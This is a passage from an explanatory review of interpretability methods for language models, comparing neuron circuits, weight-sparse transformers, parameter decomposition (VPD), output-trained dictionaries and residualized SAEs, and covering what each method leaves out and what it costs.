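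| Use error nodes to detect faulty reasoning | Retrain the detector without the error-node statistics | Other statistics do the work |

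## Methods that discard less

Researchers can also shrink the unexplained signal by changing the method. Circuits built from a model's own neurons or weights have no reconstruction error, and training a dictionary differently can make its error smaller or less harmful. All of these methods still leave something out when they shorten the description enough for people to read.

### Circuits in the model's own neurons

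The simplest way to avoid reconstruction error is to analyze neurons directly instead of using a dictionary. Neuron activations are exact, so a complete list of them omits nothing. Researchers had largely given up on neuron circuits because these circuits seemed to need far more parts than circuits of SAE features, as in tests by Marks and colleagues.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, closed this gap in Llama 3.1 8B with two changes. The first was to count different numbers as neurons. An MLP computes a long list of activations, then multiplies it by a matrix to get the shorter vector that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of that shorter vector as neurons. Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This is probably because the MLP applies its nonlinear function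 to each activation separately, but not to the entries of its output, so training tends to align concepts with single activations.

The second change was to score the neurons with relevance patching instead of integrated gradients. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement, and the rest of the model could hardly do the task without them. These circuits were as sparse as those made from SAE features, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes.

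This result covers only part of the model, because the test ablates MLP neurons and leaves the attention heads running. Relevance patching also holds attention patterns fixed, so a neuron circuit, like an attribution graph, doesn't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another.

Neuron circuits are also hard to read. When Arora and colleagues traced how a model answers the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons passed their threshold. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Their diagram therefore omits 91 percent of the neurons that the method kept. They had also excluded 12 other neurons from their circuits by hand.

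Some of the remaining descriptions fit their groups only loosely. One neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Even so, rescaling the neurons in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer.

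Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections between neurons, called edges, are even harder to interpret. A circuit for subject-verb agreement needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80 percent faithfulness.

### Training with mostly zero weights

Neurons would be easier to understand if each had only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models with this property. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually raised the share of zeros. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point.

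A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many parts of the model. Leo Gao adds in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that this approach rules out interference weights, the accidental connections that Turner and colleagues found throughout an ordinary model.

The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find a circuit, the researchers gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A switched-off node stays at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicts code equally well.

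The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The nine edges in the diagram are a sizable share of the 41 connections that the circuit's four main components have.

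A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is strong evidence for the explanation, because the test inputs were unlike those used to find the circuit. However, the circuit diagram is less complete than it looks, because its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network and components left out of the description have another 1,217.

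Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the strongest models, and they had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

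### Causal scrubbing and misleading circuits

Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. To test an explanation, a researcher replaces each activation in the circuit with its value on another input for which it should mean the same thing, and each activation outside the circuit with its value on a random input. The explanation passes if the model still does the task about as well.

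Only some of the circuits kept working when the researchers limited every node to two values, though a neuron's exact strength shouldn't matter if it only marks whether something is present. For nodes outside the circuit, the researchers used averages because random values disrupted the circuits much more. Redwood Research objects to averages because they remove variation that the model may rely on.

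Gao and colleagues argue that this matters little. Averages may put the model in an unusual state, but they expect this to harm performance far more often than help it, so a circuit should seldom look better than it is. This argument would be convincing for arbitrary ablations, but the pruning program searches a huge number of possible ablations for one that gives the right answers, and it may find one that helps by accident.

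*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) shows that pruning can create the behavior a circuit is supposed to explain. Drori first reproduced the main finding on three tasks in simple English, though the advantage of sparse models was clear on only two. He then tested a nonsense rule, that "is" must follow a clause about a man and "when" a clause about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed the rule more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning must have created the behavior by removing other parts of the model.

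Pruning can also pick the wrong mechanism for a real behavior. In another of Drori's tasks, a sentence names two people and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The prompts used for pruning always named two people of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model was right on 81 percent of prompts with two people of the same gender, so it wasn't relying on this shortcut. Many of the 77 circuits that pruning found were almost always wrong on these prompts.

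Drori mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but he now thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. His results count against the pruning program but not necessarily against sparse training. They also don't undermine the bracket experiment, in which the unpruned model failed as predicted. A commenter on his post suspects a similar problem in neuron circuits but hasn't checked. Arora and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because it ranks neurons by estimated effect instead of searching for the best-performing combination of ablations.

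### Splitting up the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to rule out such accidental circuits during training. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits a model's weights into components instead of splitting its activations into features. It writes each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each matrix uvᵀ detects one direction, v, in the layer's input and adds a multiple of another direction, u, to the layer's output. Δ is whatever the components miss, so the sum is exact by definition, just as x = x̂ + ε is. Here the remainder is small, and removing it raises the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.72 nats.

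The method discards much more when it selects the components an input needs. A second network uses the model's activations to assign every component a causal importance between 0 and 1 at each token position. Any combination of components that score 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. To enforce this, training multiplies each component by a random number between its score and 1, and penalizes any change in the output. It also runs the model with multipliers optimized to change the output as much as possible. A further penalty keeps the scores low, so that few components count as necessary.

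This rule would detect the hundred small contributions in the verb-choice example. Removing any 17 of them moves the output from −0.5 to +0.01 and changes the verb, so the method could mark at most 16 as unnecessary. The rule can also mark too much as necessary. In Niels and Iván's example of two nodes that cancel, removing only one ruins the answer, so both would count as necessary unless training merged them into one component.

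Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, decomposing every weight matrix except those that convert tokens to vectors and back. The decomposition uses about 10,000 components, of which an average of 205 are necessary at each token position. When the researchers allowed eight times as many components, the number in use hardly changed, whereas larger transcoders kept splitting their features into narrower ones. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders in a test of whether the examples for each component have something in common, but only after the researchers ignored importance scores below 0.1.

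Unlike an attribution graph, VPD covers what determines where attention heads attend. In one layer, a pair of components makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Each component is necessary on more than 96 percent of tokens, so a sparse dictionary might well have left out signals like these.

Running the model with only the necessary components raises the loss by 0.23 nats, which lowers the correct token's probability by about a fifth. This increase is substantial, but it comes from simplifying 24 matrices at once, while most splice tests replace activations at one layer. The components marked as unnecessary are also not always safe to remove. When an optimizer searched for the most harmful combination, it raised the KL divergence from the original output to 0.83 nats after 20 steps and 25 nats after 160.

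Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to eliminate this weakness completely. Unused parts of the model contain random interference, which a strong enough optimizer could combine to change the output. Counting all of this interference as necessary would make the description needlessly long. However, they have no firm rule for how much protection is enough.

### Six components or 150

The choice of ablation can matter a lot, even on a single prompt. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first searched for the components behind this prediction by removing all the others at once, as most circuit studies do. They found a graph of six components. Four carry information about gender from "princess", and two respond to the verb "lost" and favor a pronoun. With only these six, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895.

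The probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when an optimizer chose which of the other components to remove. The six components promote "her", but they can't suppress everything in the model that favors other words. A second search, which required the prediction to hold under such removals, kept 150 components. Even with these, the optimizer could lower the probability to 0.443, so the larger graph is probably incomplete too.

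An experiment with a prompt about closing an angle bracket gives more direct evidence that removing everything outside a circuit at once can mislead. When the researchers removed one layer's attention output components from the full model, the probability of the correct bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same components from a pruned graph, with everything outside the graph already removed, the probability stayed near 1, so these components would have appeared irrelevant in an ordinary circuit test.

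Bushnaq and colleagues still do not consider the 150-component graph an explanation of the computation. It is an attribution graph, so each edge gives the strength of one component's effect on another for this prompt, but not the rule that relates them. Nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Suppose a unit outputs a + b − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If a is 2 and b is 1, the graph shows contributions of 2 and 1. It doesn't show that the unit outputs 0 whenever a + b is 1 or less, so a reader couldn't predict the unit's output on another prompt.

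The edges also rely on gradients, so, like attribution patching, they can underestimate effects that pass through attention. A full explanation would describe how components combine at each nonlinear step, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study this.

### Dictionaries trained on the model's output

Researchers who keep using dictionaries can try to reduce the error or make it less harmful. Removing the dominant direction before training, preserving information that probes can detect, and letting features write to several layers, as in a cross-layer transcoder, all help in some respects. A more radical change is to train the dictionary to preserve the model's output instead of copying activations. Training then minimizes the KL divergence between the model's output with the original activation and its output with the reconstruction. The dictionary can leave out large differences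 in activations that don't affect the output and use its features for small ones that do.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It measured how well a written description predicts when a feature fires, and whether any feature in the dictionary detects a given fact about the user, such as marital status. The output-trained dictionaries seemed able to capture relevant information with fewer active features. But they stopped improving at about 72 million tokens of training text, and their coverage of facts about users got worse as the text increased. Raising the number of active features from 16 to 50 helped ordinary SAEs more. Huang and colleagues suspect that matching the output is too easy a goal to teach the dictionary much.

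Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they replaced all four MLP layers of their small model with transcoders. With ordinary training, transcoders damaged the predictions more than VPD did at the same sparsity. Training the transcoders on the output removed VPD's advantage, but their performance then depended more on test conditions matching those used in training. Their features were also less coherent than VPD's components.

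A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output can also reach the right answer while skipping a step the model uses. Suppose a model first works out "Texas" from "Dallas" and later uses it to find "Austin". A dictionary at the middle layer could have a feature that goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". Its outputs would match the model's on this question, but the "Texas" step would be missing. A small effect on the output is therefore weaker evidence that a dictionary is faithful if the dictionary was trained to keep that effect small.

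### Dictionaries with a linear shortcut

A skip transcoder keeps the usual goal of predicting a layer's output but adds a linear path from its input x:

ŷ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + Sx + b

S is a learned matrix that can use every dimension of the input without reducing sparsity. This suits it to dense signals. For example, S could exactly carry the earlier signal that was always +0.5 or −0.5, without an active feature. The sparse features then only have to account for the nonlinear part of the layer.

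This moves some of the signal from the error into S without giving it a label. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, S has almost 17 million entries. The change still helps with tracing, because a researcher can follow a signal back through a fixed matrix but not through an error node.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, use a linear shortcut between layers. Much of the residual stream at one layer is already present several layers earlier, so separate SAEs spend features on the same information. Residualized SAEs (ReSAEs) first fit a linear prediction of the later activation h₂ from the earlier one h₁, then train the later SAE only on the remainder:

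r = h₂ − (Ah₁ + c)

The method rebuilds h₂ by applying A and c to the reconstruction of h₁ and adding the SAE's reconstruction of r. An error at the first layer therefore passes into the second and any later layers.

In Pythia-1.4B, Poduval and colleagues trained dictionaries at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18. ReSAEs explained less of the activation variance than ordinary SAEs (78 to 86 percent against 82 to 90 percent, depending on the number of active features). But when each dictionary received activations from the unmodified model, ReSAEs preserved the model's predictions better at every setting. With 320 active features per layer, the loss rose by 0.14 nats.

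This comparison favors ReSAEs in two ways. Replacing the whole residual stream at layer 18 erases the effects of the earlier replacements, so in this version of the test only the last reconstruction affects the output. A ReSAE's reconstruction at layer 18 also uses features from all four dictionaries, while an ordinary SAE's uses only features from its own dictionary. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary SAE four times as many active features.

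When each dictionary instead received activations already changed by the earlier ones, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active features and ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320. The combined damage from ReSAEs was also closer to the sum of the damage at each layer separately. For ordinary SAEs, the combined damage was much less than that sum, which made it harder to predict.

ReSAE features were easier to use for detecting concepts than ordinary SAE features, especially when few features could be active. With 40 active features, classifiers that used five features were right 87.9 percent of the time with ReSAEs and 84.9 percent with ordinary SAEs. The gap almost disappeared with 320 active features. ReSAEs also did better in most of the feature tests on Gemma-2-9B.

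### Remaining gaps and costs

The largest models in the table are those in the studies above, and the last row combines output-trained dictionaries with ReSAEs.

| Method | What it still leaves out | Main cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron circuits | How attention heads choose where to attend, and most of the circuit once people draw a diagram | Hundreds of neurons to interpret for one answer | Gemma 2 9B |
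| Weight-sparse models | Variation in every node that pruning switches off | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| VPD | Components with low importance, and the rules by which components combine | Decomposing the whole model, then about 150 components to interpret for one word | 67 million parameters |
| Output-trained dictionaries and ReSAEs | A remaining error, and the contents of any linear shortcut | Training new dictionaries | Gemma-2-9B |

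For an existing model with billions of parameters, neuron circuits are the easiest of these to try, because they need no new training. Their main weakness is that researchers have mostly tested them by setting all the omitted neurons to their average values at once. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that this test overrates small circuits in much of the literature. A researcher could check the 200-neuron agreement circuits by using an optimizer to choose which of the other neurons to ablate. The same neurons should be ablated across a whole batch of prompts, so that the choice doesn't overfit to noise in individual prompts. If the model then picked the wrong verb, the circuit would be missing neurons that the model needs.
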